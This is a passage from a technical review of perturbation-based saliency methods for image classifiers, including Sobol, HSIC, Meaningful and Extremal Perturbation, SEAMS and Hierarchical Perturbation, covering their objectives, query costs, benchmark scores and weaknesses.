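They also measured how quickly each method's map approached the one it produced after 10,000 queries, this time using 7 × 7 grids for both. After 1,000 queries, the rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE, and after 7,000 it was 0.97 and 0.73. The comparison may favor Sobol, because its sequence is fixed and a shorter run can reuse masks from the longer one. It also measures repeatability, so a method that settles quickly on an inaccurate map would still score well.

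Fel and colleagues found the Sobol maps sparser than those from RISE. One reason is that the Sobol masks have a finer grid, hard edges and no random shift, so they blur the map less. Another is that, if the output is a sum of contributions, a cell's index is proportional to the square of its contribution. A fork that contributes 0.55 and a plate that contributes 0.10 then score about 30 to 1 instead of 5.5 to 1. Squaring makes the map look sharper without changing the ranking of these two objects, so it would not affect deletion or insertion.

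Squaring also removes the sign, so a region that counts against the class can score as high as one that counts for it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a variant that hides each cell once and makes its index positive if the output for the class falls and negative if it rises. They recommend it for photographs with several kinds of object, where hiding an object of another class may change the output most.

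### Measuring dependence with fewer queries

Estimating the Sobol index requires a separate set of altered masks for every cell. *Making Sense of Dependence* avoids this by using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. For each cell, the method compares every pair of masks, checking whether the cell is in the same state in both and how close the two outputs are. The cell gets a high score if pairs with the cell in the same state also tend to have similar outputs. The method uses the same set of masks to score all 49 cells of a 7 × 7 grid.

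The masks come from Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each cell's values into equal slices and uses every slice once. For cells that are either on or off, this should leave each one visible in about half of the masks, so little of the counting noise remains. The paper uses 764 or 1,536 queries, roughly a tenth or a fifth of RISE's 8,000. It reports these results for ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

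| Method | Seconds per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8.4 | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Sobol | 5.3 | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| HSIC, 764 queries | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.470 |
| HSIC, 1,536 queries | 1.7 | 0.105 | 0.481 |

Doubling the number of queries hardly changed the HSIC scores. RISE beat Sobol on deletion here, but Fel and colleagues had found the reverse, so gaps of this size do not establish which method is more accurate. On a third test, which compares heatmap scores with the drop in output after removing random groups of pixels, RISE scored 0.182 and the two HSIC versions scored 0.202 and 0.187, with error margins of about 0.035.

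The HSIC maps are sharper than RISE's, although both methods use a 7 × 7 grid. HSIC gives each cell one score and interpolates between cells only at the end, whereas RISE blurs and shifts every mask. *Making Sense of Dependence* attributes the split between the deletion and insertion scores to this sharpness, but sharpness cannot fully explain the scores, because the split reversed in the paper's own test on an object detector. There, HSIC did worse than a version of RISE on deletion (0.088 against 0.074) and better on insertion (0.658 against 0.634), even though the RISE maps were often blurry.

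### Irregular cells and guided search

Sakowicz's method, VRISE, keeps RISE's random sampling but changes the shape of the cells. It scatters random points over the photograph and assigns every pixel to its nearest point, which produces irregular polygons called Voronoi cells. A Gaussian blur softens their edges. Because VRISE uses many different sets of polygons, the borders fall in different places from mask to mask, as they do with RISE's random shift. Sakowicz expected irregular cells to fit objects more closely than large squares.

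VRISE also discards masks that hide everything or nothing, since they cannot show which region matters. With the original RISE settings this saves practically no queries, because the chance of such a mask is 2 in 2^49. With a 4 × 4 grid and a 10% chance of each cell being visible, about 19% of masks would hide the whole photograph.

Sakowicz reports that VRISE modestly improved insertion and deletion scores in all his ImageNet comparisons, and improved them more for photographs with several objects of the same class. Accuracy in the pointing game improved only with large cells. Irregular cells recover some of the detail that a coarse grid loses, but VRISE does not reduce the number of queries the way Sobol and HSIC do.

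All these methods can choose their masks before seeing any output. *BOREx* (2022) instead uses Bayesian optimisation, so each result helps to choose the next query. This technique fits a statistical model to the outputs so far, estimates the result of each untested option and the uncertainty of that estimate, and tries the option that looks most useful. *BOREx* takes a heatmap made by another method as a first guess and refines it. In its experiments on image and video classifiers, the refined maps improved on the starting maps by a statistically significant amount.

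Any saving in computation depends on the starting map, because making that map adds to the computation needed for refinement. A good starting map can direct queries to the regions that matter, where they may add detail. If the map is poor, important regions may get few queries, and the statistical model will then estimate their scores from similar masks. Such a model is usually built on the assumption that similar masks give similar outputs, so its estimates are smooth even where it has little data.

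## Masks found by optimisation

RISE and its successors query the model with many masks and combine the results. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) instead searched for a single mask that lowers the class probability as much as possible while hiding as little of the photograph as possible. Their method, Meaningful Perturbation, treats the mask as a grid of adjustable numbers and improves it by gradient descent. Each step calculates how a slight change in each number would affect the result, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve it.

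### The objective

As before, a mask value of 1 means visible and 0 means hidden. The method looks for the mask *m* that minimises

λ₁ · sum over cells of (1 − *m*) + λ₂ · sum over neighbouring cells of |difference in *m*|³ + *f*(*x*ₘ).

The first term is the area term, which charges for every hidden cell. Without it, the best mask would often hide the whole photograph. The second is a total-variation penalty, which charges for differences between neighbouring cells. The third is the class probability for the altered image, in which a strong blur replaces the hidden parts. (The paper's formula for the blur has the mask the wrong way round, but the objective makes sense only if 1 means visible.)

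Fong and Vedaldi used a grid of 28 × 28 cells, each covering 8 × 8 pixels, with λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.01. If we take the formula literally, these weights set penalties in units of probability. Hiding a fork that fills a fifth of the photograph, or 157 cells, adds an area penalty of about 0.016. A hard edge adds 0.01 for each pair of cells it separates. Because the differences between neighbouring cells are cubed, a slope spread over four cells adds only a sixteenth as much, so optimisation favours soft edges. Hiding a compact fork with soft edges adds a total penalty of roughly 0.05 but lowers the probability by 0.55, so it greatly improves the objective.

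Hiding the plate as well adds about another 0.05 to the penalty. If that lowers the probability by a further 0.10, the drop outweighs the penalty, and the finished mask hides both objects. The heatmap is the mask with its values reversed, so the fork and the plate can look equally important although their effects differ greatly. A mask value shows whether hiding a cell lowered the output enough to outweigh the penalty, but it doesn't measure the size of the drop.

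The search starts from the smallest central disc that produces 99% of the drop caused by blurring the whole photograph. It stops after 300 steps, whether or not the mask has settled. Each step takes one query and one backward pass. Gradient descent is a local search, so it can miss a better mask that looks very different from the starting disc.

This version is the "deletion game". Fong and Vedaldi also describe a "preservation game", which looks for the smallest region that keeps the probability high when everything else is hidden. The two games can select different regions: if either of two forks is enough for the network, the preservation game needs to show only one, but the deletion game has to hide both.

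In one of Fong and Vedaldi's (2017) photographs, labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask hid a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They checked this by blurring each object by hand, and blurring the spoon changed the classifier's output more. They suggest that ImageNet's chocolate sauce photographs contain more spoons than jars.

### Why smoothness is imposed

Without restrictions on the mask, the optimiser often finds a pattern that disrupts the network's output instead of covering the evidence. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial images, in which many small changes, each chosen to push the output the same way, add up to a large effect. The calculations used in gradient descent on a mask are very similar to those used to create such images. A full-resolution mask also has a separate value for every pixel, so the optimiser can make many small changes of this kind.

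In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) started with a fully hidden photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, and had an optimiser reveal parts of it to raise the probability of "limousine". The probability rose, even though the mask could only control how much of the photograph's own colours showed. Used as a heatmap, the mask would have marked evidence for a limousine in a photograph without one. The revealed pattern was so faint that they had to amplify it sevenfold to make it visible in print.

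Fong and Vedaldi found similar failures when lowering the probability of the correct class. In one photograph, the mask consisted of swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it had sharp marks in the sky and did not cover the pole, which it should have hidden. Both optimisations included a total-variation penalty, the second at the standard weight, so the penalty alone was not enough to prevent these failures. The second mask's fill was a constant colour. Constant colours and noise make such patterns easier to create than a blur does, because they add sharp contrasts.

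An adversarial mask records a real response of the network. It can even get an excellent deletion score, since hiding the marked pixels makes the output drop sharply. But the drop comes from a pattern that the mask adds to the photograph. Fong and Vedaldi accept that such patterns explain part of a network's behaviour, but they want to explain how it behaves on ordinary images.

### What the safeguards give up

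Their solution combines several restrictions on the mask. The last column follows from the settings.

| Safeguard | Setting | What it blocks | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution mask | 28 × 28 cells, each 8 pixels wide | patterns of single pixels | hiding anything narrower than 8 pixels by itself |
| Blur of the enlarged mask | Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels | sharp mask edges | precise borders, since an edge takes about 13 pixels to go from 10% to 90% hidden |
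| Jitter | random shifts of 0 to 3 pixels | patterns that work only in exact alignment | differences finer than the shifts |
| Total-variation penalty | λ₂ = 0.01, differences cubed | scattered cells and jagged outlines | evidence that is small, thin or scattered |

The smoothness penalty is severe for scattered evidence. An isolated, fully hidden cell differs from four neighbours, so its smoothness penalty is 0.04, or 400 times its area penalty. The total penalty for 20 such cells would outweigh the drop in probability even if the probability fell from 0.80 to zero. Half-hidden cells add only about 0.005 each, but they remove less evidence. A compact block of 100 cells with hard edges has a total penalty of 0.41, compared with about 4 for 100 isolated cells.

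The blur would weaken thin masks even if the penalty were zero. Suppose one tine of the fork is 8 pixels wide and the mask fully hides a single row of cells along it. After the blur, the mask is only about 58% opaque along the middle of the tine. An isolated cell would be about a third opaque. To hide the tine fully, the mask also has to hide the tablecloth on both sides, and the heatmap will then mark the tablecloth as important.

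Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method, Meaningful Perturbation, did not produce clear heatmaps for small objects, and attributed this to the area and total-variation terms. In the pointing game on about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Meaningful Perturbation scored 37.5%. A sliding grey patch scored 44.5%. Sliding circles with soft edges and a blurred fill scored 45.4%, so those two features cannot explain Meaningful Perturbation's low score. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well on this test, because the smallest region that matters may not include the most obvious part of the labelled object.

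There is better evidence that the safeguards keep out adversarial patterns. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their finished masks further, turned them into on-off shapes, and applied them to 5,000 photographs, filling the masked regions with a constant colour, noise or a blur. The class probability fell quickly with all three fills, although the optimiser had used only the blur. A pattern that depended on exact mask values or a particular fill would probably not have had this effect.

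### Extremal Perturbation fixes the area

The objective of Meaningful Perturbation adds up an area, a roughness and a probability, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and nothing in the method shows which mask is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed this trade-off. Their method, Extremal Perturbation, fixes the visible area in advance and allows only smooth masks. It then looks for the mask that gives the highest output:

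*m*ₐ = the smooth mask with area *a* that maximises *f*(*x*ₘ).

Here *f* is usually the raw score for the class, and a blur again replaces the hidden parts.

To enforce the area, the method sorts all mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. For example, if five cells have values 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.3 and the target area is 40%, the sorted values are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the target list is 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.27 here. Fong and colleagues multiply this penalty by 300 and double the multiplier twice during the search. The final mask has almost exactly the required area, and nearly all its values are close to 0 or 1.

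Ordinary blurring would spoil this, because it averages each value with its neighbours. If a row of cells has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, a typical small blur turns them into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, and no cell is fully visible any more. Extremal Perturbation starts from a coarser grid of values and uses a different operator, called max-convolution:

*m*(*u*) = the largest value, over all positions *v*, of *k*(*u* − *v*) · *m̄*(*v*).

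Here *m̄* is the mask before smoothing, and *k* is a small bump with a height of 1 at its centre. If the bump falls to 0.5 at the next cell and 0 beyond that, the row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. The visible cell stays fully visible, and the mask never changes faster than the bump does. In practice the method uses a softened version of the maximum, so that gradient descent can adjust more than one value at a time.

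This guarantee also limits how fine the mask's detail can be. Every fully visible point makes a soft disc around it visible too, so the mask cannot show a thin tine without some of the tablecloth. The restriction rules out sharper masks even if they would give a much higher output, whereas a large enough gain in output can outweigh a total-variation penalty.

To find the smallest sufficient area, Fong and colleagues run the search separately for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the photograph. They choose the smallest area for which the model's output is at least as high as for the intact photograph. Each search stops after 1,600 steps, so all six take 9,600 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Only these six areas are tested, so if 10% fails and 20% succeeds, the true minimum could lie anywhere between them. If 1% of the photograph would be enough, the result will still be 5%.

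Fong and colleagues argue that one such mask is informative about many others, because no smaller mask can produce an equally high output. This is true by definition for the best mask of each size, but gradient descent may not find that mask. The claim also applies only to smooth masks. A mask made of a few thin lines, which the smoothness constraint excludes, might produce an equally high output with a much smaller area.

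A nearly binary mask doesn't show which parts of the chosen region matter more. If it shows both the fork and the plate, both get a value of about 1, even if one affects the output more. The mask also lacks the single highest point that the pointing game requires. For that test, Fong and colleagues optimised masks for four smaller areas, added them up and blurred the sum with a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels on a 224-pixel photograph. Pixels could then be ranked, because one that appears in all four masks scores higher than one that appears only in the largest.

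On VOC07 photographs, the blurred sum scored 88.0% with VGG16 and 88.9% with ResNet50, compared with 86.9% and 86.4% for RISE in the same experiments. These scores are for the blurred sum, not for any single extremal mask. The blur moves the highest point towards the middle of the region, which may help that point land inside the object.

### Small masks that guide larger ones

Coarse masks lose detail and fine ones are open to adversarial patterns, so Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) combine several sizes in *Hierarchical Dynamic Masks for Visual Explanation of Neural Networks*. For photographs of birds, they start with six small masks, from 6 × 6 to 11 × 11 cells. They optimise each one to keep the output close to its original value while showing as little of the photograph as possible.

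The method then uses each small mask to guide larger ones. It enlarges the finished mask, multiplies it by a new mask with more cells, and optimises only the new mask. Repeated doubling takes a 6 × 6 mask through 12 × 12 and 24 × 24 up to 192 × 192. Where the coarse mask is close to zero, the product is too, so the finer mask has little effect there. This makes adversarial patterns harder to form, but it also makes it harder for a finer mask to recover evidence that the coarse one missed. Using several starting sizes reduces this risk. Finally, the method adds up all the masks and keeps the highest-scoring quarter of the pixels.

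Peng and colleagues then hide the regions they found and repeat the whole search on what remains. After three rounds, they combine the maps using weights that never increase from one round to the next. They optimise for 800 steps per image, then use another 400 to combine the maps. Their formulas produce more than 50 masks per round, and the paper is unclear about whether each mask needs its own 800 steps. If so, the total number of steps is far higher.

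On 2,000 bird photographs, with a ResNet50 network, the full method had a deletion score of 0.045 and an insertion score of 0.819, compared with 0.052 and 0.758 for Meaningful Perturbation. A single round scored 0.046 and 0.817, so most of the improvement came before the repeated search. The extra rounds mainly increased the share of the heatmap that fell on the bird, from 53.8% to 58.0%. That makes the map more plausible, but it cannot show that the network used the whole bird.

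### Evidence that smooth masks miss

Some real evidence is too fine for any of these masks to isolate. Wagner and colleagues mention the tiny bleeding vessels that can decide a medical diagnosis. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) describe patterns that overlap, such as an outline over a texture. A smooth mask has to show or hide both, even if the network uses only the outline.

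Wagner and colleagues replaced smoothing with a rule about the network's internal units. A unit may respond to the altered image only if it also responded to the original, and no more strongly than it did to the original. With this rule, the optimiser could no longer turn the lizard into a limousine, even though it adjusted every pixel and colour separately. The rule prevents the mask from creating new features, as long as each unit stands for one feature. It still allows the mask to weaken existing features in unnatural combinations, for instance by removing everything that counts against a class.

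Kolek and colleagues' method, ShearletX, breaks the photograph into shearlets, which are elongated ripples of many sizes and directions that add up to the image, and masks these instead of pixels. It optimises the mask to keep the class probability high with few shearlets and little total brightness, and it uses no smoothness penalty. They define an artefact as an edge in the explanation that the photograph does not contain, and they prove that masking shearlets cannot create such edges in an idealised, continuous image. The proof does not cover other kinds of artefact. The result is a simplified picture that separates the outline from the texture, rather than a heatmap with one score per pixel.

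Networks may also rely on evidence that is both fine and scattered. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports small sets of pixels from CIFAR-10 images that networks classified with at least 99% confidence when all other pixels were set to zero. Such a set could be adversarial, or it could reflect a real regularity in the photographs. To find out which, the paper trains new classifiers on only 5% of the pixels in each image. If a new classifier also does well on unseen images reduced in the same way, the pixels carry usable information, even if people see no meaning in them. A smoothness rule would exclude such pixels in either case, because it depends only on the shape of the mask.

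### SEAMS

SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced in July 2026, has no total-variation term and adjusts a mask value for every pixel. It minimises

average of (output for the altered image − original output)² + 2α,

where α is a budget for the visible share of the photograph. The method scales the mask so that its average equals α and then caps every value at 1. A pixel can therefore become more visible only at the expense of others, which makes most values end up near 0 or 1. For the class probability, the final budget averaged about 1.5% of the photograph on one of the networks, in a test on ten images.

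SEAMS relies on random changes to the altered image instead of a smoothness penalty. At every step it rotates the image by up to 25 degrees, zooms in, shifts it, changes its colours, and sometimes mirrors or blurs it. The output must stay close to the original value throughout, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions helps little. These changes extend the jitter in Meaningful Perturbation. They discourage some fine detail, since zooming and blurring alter single pixels, but thin evidence that survives them can remain. The fill is a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the photograph.

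Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS on two vision transformers, which are networks that cut a photograph into patches and compare them with one another. On a scale from 0 to 100, the insertion scores were:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| DAVE, a gradient method for transformers | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| iGOS++, another optimised mask | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 48.8 | 48.8 |

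This test started from a plain average colour instead of a blurred photograph, so its scores are not comparable with RISE's original scores. SEAMS did less well when Trędowicz and colleagues removed the highest-scored pixels first and filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels. With ViT-B/16, the output averaged 39.7 for SEAMS and 27.4 for iGOS++, where lower is better. SEAMS looks for pixels that are enough for the network's prediction, and removing them may leave other evidence that is also enough.

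When a photograph shows several instances of one object, such as strawberries in a basket, SEAMS usually marks one or a few, while DAVE marks them all. Trędowicz and colleagues give fourteen examples and regard this as correct, because one strawberry can be enough to preserve the network's output. But the unmarked strawberries may be just as useful to the network, so a low value in a SEAMS map does not mean that a pixel is unimportant.

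The choice can also vary between runs. On a smaller transformer, masks from different random starts overlapped by 62% on average (shared area divided by combined area). For their benchmark, Trędowicz and colleagues took the median of three masks at each pixel, which keeps a pixel only if at least two masks show it. If the three masks each showed a different strawberry, the median would contain none of them.

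In the benchmark, 500 steps with four distorted copies and three masks took 6,000 forward and backward passes and 49 seconds per image. Extremal Perturbation took 40 seconds for the same number of passes. More steps do not always help. In a test on 100 images that kept only the top 10% of pixels, the class probability fell from 79.6% after 50 steps to 73.1% after 500. Longer runs make the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer of the pixels that the test keeps.

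In the full version of this test, SEAMS kept a class probability of 74.2% on ViT-B/16, and Extremal Perturbation only 23.7%. The test favours scattered pixels because it fills the gaps by interpolating between the pixels it keeps, so an even scatter lets it rebuild much of the photograph. The lower score therefore doesn't show that smooth masks miss most of the evidence. On the smaller transformer, a random scatter of 10% of the pixels kept a probability of 51.6%, and a solid box in the centre kept 13.5%. The SEAMS mask kept 58.8%, only 7 points more than the random scatter.

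Trędowicz and colleagues also applied the masks from this transformer to ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has a different design. The SEAMS masks kept 53.6% there, against 43.9% for the random scatter. A pattern that exploited a quirk of one network would probably have lost most of its advantage on the other. SEAMS therefore seems to find some real evidence without a smoothness penalty, although adversarial patterns sometimes work on more than one network.

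## Hierarchical Perturbation: coarse regions first, then finer ones

RISE and most methods that optimise a mask do the same amount of computation on every photograph. Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe) instead uses early results to choose later queries. It hides large squares first, then hides smaller squares only where the large ones lowered the output. This saves many queries when only one small object matters. But a single coarse test can also rule out a region containing evidence that hiding smaller squares would have revealed.

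### The algorithm

For a 224 × 224 photograph, HiPe works like this:

1. Run the model on the intact photograph, and start with a heatmap of zeros.
2. Divide the photograph into a grid of 8 × 8 cells, each 28 pixels wide. The number 8 is the base-2 logarithm of the photograph's shorter side (7.8), rounded.
3. Hide a square of 2 × 2 cells by filling it with its own mean colour, and run the model. Do this for every position of the square on the grid.
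4. Whenever the output falls, add the drop to every pixel in the hidden square. If the output rises, add nothing.
5. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and highest values in the heatmap.
6. Double the number of cells along each side. On this finer grid, keep only the 2 × 2 squares that contain at least one pixel at or above the threshold.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with the remaining squares. Stop when the next grid's cells would be less than 4 pixels wide, or when no square passes the threshold.

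Written as formulas, with *h* for the heatmap and *R* for the hidden square, steps 4 and 5 are

*h*(*i*) ← *h*(*i*) + max(0, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *R* hidden)) for every pixel *i* in *R*,

*T* = min *h* + (max *h* − min *h*) / 2.

Statisticians call *T* the mid-range. Neighbouring squares overlap by half, so a feature on the border of one square lies inside another. The overlap raises the number of queries in the first round from 16 to 49.

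Two details in the paper by Cooper and colleagues conflict with the rest of their description, and the 2022 journal version repeats both. The first is the formula for updating the heatmap, which multiplies the drop by |*M* − 1|. The paper defines the mask *M* as 1 inside the hidden square and 0 outside it, so the formula would credit every pixel except the hidden ones. The method makes sense only if the hidden square gets the credit, as in step 4.

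The second is the size of the smallest square, which the paper gives as 4 × 4 pixels. The paper's stopping rule keeps cells at least 4 pixels wide, and each square is two cells wide, so no square should be narrower than 8 pixels. A 4 × 4 square on a 256-pixel image would need one more doubling of the grid than the rule seems to allow. Under the rule, a 224-pixel photograph gets grids of 8, 16 and 32 cells per side, with hidden squares 56, 28 and 14 pixels wide.

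### Counting the queries

On a grid with *n* cells per side, a 2 × 2 square has (*n* − 1)² positions. The three grids therefore have 49, 225 and 961 positions, or 1,235 in all. The finest grid covers the same positions as a sliding patch 14 pixels wide with a stride of 7. If every square passed the threshold, HiPe would need 29% more queries than that sliding patch, so any reduction in queries comes from the squares it skips.

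Suppose the fork from the earlier examples fits exactly into a block of four cells on the first grid, and the plate fits into another block well away from it. Hiding the whole fork lowers the output by 0.55, hiding half of it by 0.25 and hiding a quarter by 0.10. For the plate, the drops are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02. Nothing else in the photograph matters. (All these numbers are invented.)

Four squares cover each cell of the fork. One hides the whole fork, two hide half of it and one hides a quarter, so the cell's heat is 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 1.15. The same calculation for the other cells gives this heatmap after the first round:

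| Cells | Number of cells | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 4 | 1.15 |
| Sharing a side with the fork | 8 | 0.35 |
| Touching a corner of the fork | 4 | 0.10 |
| Plate | 4 | 0.20 |
| Around the plate | 12 | 0.06 or 0.02 |
| Everywhere else | 32 | 0 |

The lowest heat is 0 and the highest is 1.15, so the threshold is 0.575 and only the fork's four cells exceed it. On the next grid, the fork is four cells wide. A 2 × 2 square can overlap it in five positions along each axis, so HiPe tests 25 squares and skips the other 200.

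A square in the second round hides at most a quarter of the fork. If each such square lowers the output by 0.10, a pixel in the middle of the fork gains 0.40 and reaches 1.55. The threshold rises to about 0.78, and the whole fork passes again. In the third round the fork is eight cells wide, which allows 9 × 9 = 81 squares. HiPe therefore uses 49 + 25 + 81 = 155 queries, about an eighth of the full 1,235, plus one for the intact photograph.

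HiPe saves much less when the evidence is spread out. Suppose each of the 64 cells on the first grid contributes 0.01 to the output. Four squares cover each inner cell, and each square lowers the output by 0.04, so the cell's heat is 0.16. An edge cell lies under only two squares and gets 0.08, and a corner cell lies under one and gets 0.04. The threshold is then 0.10, so the 36 inner cells pass, and HiPe has to test 169 of the 225 squares in the second round.

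The border cells fail only because fewer squares cover them. HiPe, as published, adds up the drops for each cell without dividing by the number of squares covering it, whereas the usual sliding-patch method does divide. An object at the edge of a photograph therefore gets a lower saliency score than the same object in the middle, and is more likely to be excluded.

### Speed and test results

Cooper and colleagues compared HiPe with other methods on a ResNet50 network, using photographs from COCO and VOC07. They timed each method on 1,000 random photographs with the same graphics card. These are the COCO results for HiPe, two other methods that hide parts of the image, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients:

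| Method | Seconds per image | Pointing game (%) | Pointing game, difficult subset (%) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.94 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 25.87 | 55.6 | – | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 53.4 | 55.7 | 46.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

HiPe was about 28 times as fast as RISE and 57 times as fast as Extremal Perturbation. RISE ran roughly 310 masks a second in this comparison. If each HiPe query took as long as a RISE mask, HiPe used about 290 queries per photograph, nearly twice as many as in the fork example but less than a quarter as many as the full search.

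This comparison uses RISE and Extremal Perturbation at their default settings. Cooper and colleagues note that both could run faster with fewer masks or steps, but would then produce noisier maps. Other methods, such as HSIC with 764 queries, have also narrowed the speed gap.

In the pointing game on COCO, HiPe scored about one percentage point below RISE and Extremal Perturbation, but it beat Extremal Perturbation on the difficult subset. Cooper and colleagues took the other methods' accuracies from earlier papers. For VOC07, where HiPe scored 85.6%, they list 88.9% for RISE and 86.3% for Extremal Perturbation, whereas Fong and colleagues had reported 86.4% and 88.9%. Since published results for the same method differ by more than two points, a one-point gap cannot establish which method is better.

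HiPe had the best insertion score of the nine methods on COCO, and it tied with Grad-CAM on VOC07. Cooper and colleagues expected it to do well because it builds its maps by altering the image, as the insertion test does. They say RISE does this too, and attribute RISE's slightly lower score to its random masks. But the deletion test also alters the image, and there HiPe did worse than six methods on COCO, including RISE. Another of the six was Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the random-weights test, so the deletion result is weak evidence against HiPe. The insertion result alone also cannot show that HiPe is more accurate.

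Cooper and colleagues also tested whether HiPe's maps depend on the class. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, then made maps for all ten classes on one example of each digit. The maps differed by class: on a zero, for example, the map for "zero" marked the whole ring, while the map for "six" marked the left side. This check is useful because an edge filter would produce the same map for every class, but it doesn't measure whether the marked strokes mattered most.

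### Sharp where the heat is high

The resolution of a HiPe map varies across the image. In the example, the map has details 7 pixels wide over the fork, while over the plate it keeps the first grid's blocks of 28 × 28 pixels. All 784 pixels in such a block have the same heat, so a deletion test has to remove them in an arbitrary order.

Readers can easily mistake a flat block beside a finely detailed area for evidence that nothing inside the block stands out, but HiPe did not test smaller regions within it. Only a block's size on the map shows whether HiPe tested it once or three times. The level of detail therefore varies across the map, whereas a blur would at least affect all of it equally.

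HiPe fills each mask cell evenly, without soft edges, and does not smooth the finished map. Cooper and colleagues report that soft-edged masks like those of RISE slightly worsened HiPe's results. The map still contains some blur because the coarse rounds remain in the total. A pixel in the middle of the fork gets 1.15 from the first round and 0.40 from the second. If a 14-pixel square hides a sixteenth of the fork and lowers the output by 0.02, the third round adds 0.08. About 70% of the pixel's total then comes from squares 56 pixels wide. The finest squares give the fork a crisp outline but add little to the values inside it.

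Compact evidence accumulates more heat. Suppose all the evidence is in a logo that fits inside one 7-pixel cell. In every round, four squares cover the logo and each lowers the output by 0.55, which adds 2.20 to the logo's heat. After three rounds the logo has a heat of 6.60, compared with 1.63 for the middle of the fork, although hiding either object lowers the output by the same amount. The sum of the drops therefore measures concentration as well as importance. This helps HiPe place a sharp peak on small objects, but it makes heats misleading for comparing large objects with small ones.

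HiPe seems to do best on small objects. Cooper and colleagues suspect that RISE and Extremal Perturbation missed the fork in their photograph because both methods' settings limit the size of the region they can find. HiPe does not need the size to be set in advance, because it tries several.

### Why the threshold depends on one score

The mid-range depends only on the lowest and highest values in the heatmap. Cooper and colleagues prefer it to a fixed threshold because scores vary from photograph to photograph, and finding a good fixed value would take extensive trials. They also prefer it to the mean because the mid-range is extremely sensitive to outliers. When a small region has a very high score, the threshold rises with it, and HiPe quickly concentrates on that region.

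In the example with the fork and plate, the average heat over all 64 cells is about 0.14. If HiPe used this as its threshold, the plate (0.20) and the eight cells beside the fork (0.35) would pass, and HiPe would test 85 squares in the second round instead of 25. Some of those squares would cover only bare tablecloth, but testing the others would show which part of the plate mattered.

Cooper and colleagues compared the two thresholds on artificial images of 256 × 256 pixels, each with a blurred spot in the centre that was either 4 or 32 pixels across. The "model" added up the pixel values, so the correct heatmap was known. The mid-range gave maps comparable to those from the mean, with far fewer masks. For both spot sizes, they judged HiPe's maps better than a RISE map made from 8,000 masks.

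An image with one spot on an empty background is the best case for the mid-range, because there is no other spot to discard. A fairer test would put a weak spot beside a strong one. *Model agnostic interpretability* (Cooper, 2024), a doctoral thesis that presents HiPe, also introduces the Proxy Model Test, a new way to evaluate heatmaps. Models whose correct heatmap is known are well suited to the two-spot test, since researchers can make the second spot as weak as they like and check when it disappears.

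Because the threshold depends on the highest heat, the map can also be unstable. Suppose a spoon in the same photograph has a heat of 0.60 after the first round. With the fork at 1.15, the threshold is 0.575 and the spoon passes. If faint noise in the photograph raises the fork's heat to 1.25, the threshold becomes 0.625. The spoon then fails, and its part of the map shows coarse blocks instead of fine detail, although its heat has not changed. HiPe uses no random masks, so it always gives the same map for the same photograph, but its maps for two nearly identical photographs can still differ in this way.

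A single misleading query can have the same effect. The output may fall only because the filled square makes the image out-of-distribution. The drop still adds to the heat of all four cells under the square. If it raises the highest value in the map, it also raises the threshold for everything else.

### Evidence that never gets a second test

Once a region has fallen below the threshold, it cannot rise above it again by itself. HiPe only adds to the heatmap, so the lowest and highest values cannot fall, and neither can the mid-range threshold calculated from them. A region that gets no further squares keeps its old heat and stays below the threshold. The only exception is a narrow strip beside a surviving region, where overlapping squares may still add heat.

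HiPe drops the plate because its heat is low compared with the fork's. If the fork were not in the photograph, the highest heat would be 0.20 and the threshold 0.10, so HiPe would examine the plate in detail. The map of the plate therefore depends on what else is in the photograph, even if the network's use of the plate does not change.

Spreading evidence out has a similar effect. Suppose the plate is replaced with a patterned tablecloth that contributes 0.01 in each of 25 cells. Its total contribution is 0.25, two and a half times the plate's, but a square over four of its cells lowers the output by only 0.04. The heat in the middle of the cloth reaches 0.16, less than the plate's 0.20, and every part of the cloth drops out after the first round. This is a serious problem for networks that recognise textures or backgrounds, because the evidence they use may cover much of the photograph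 without being strong anywhere.

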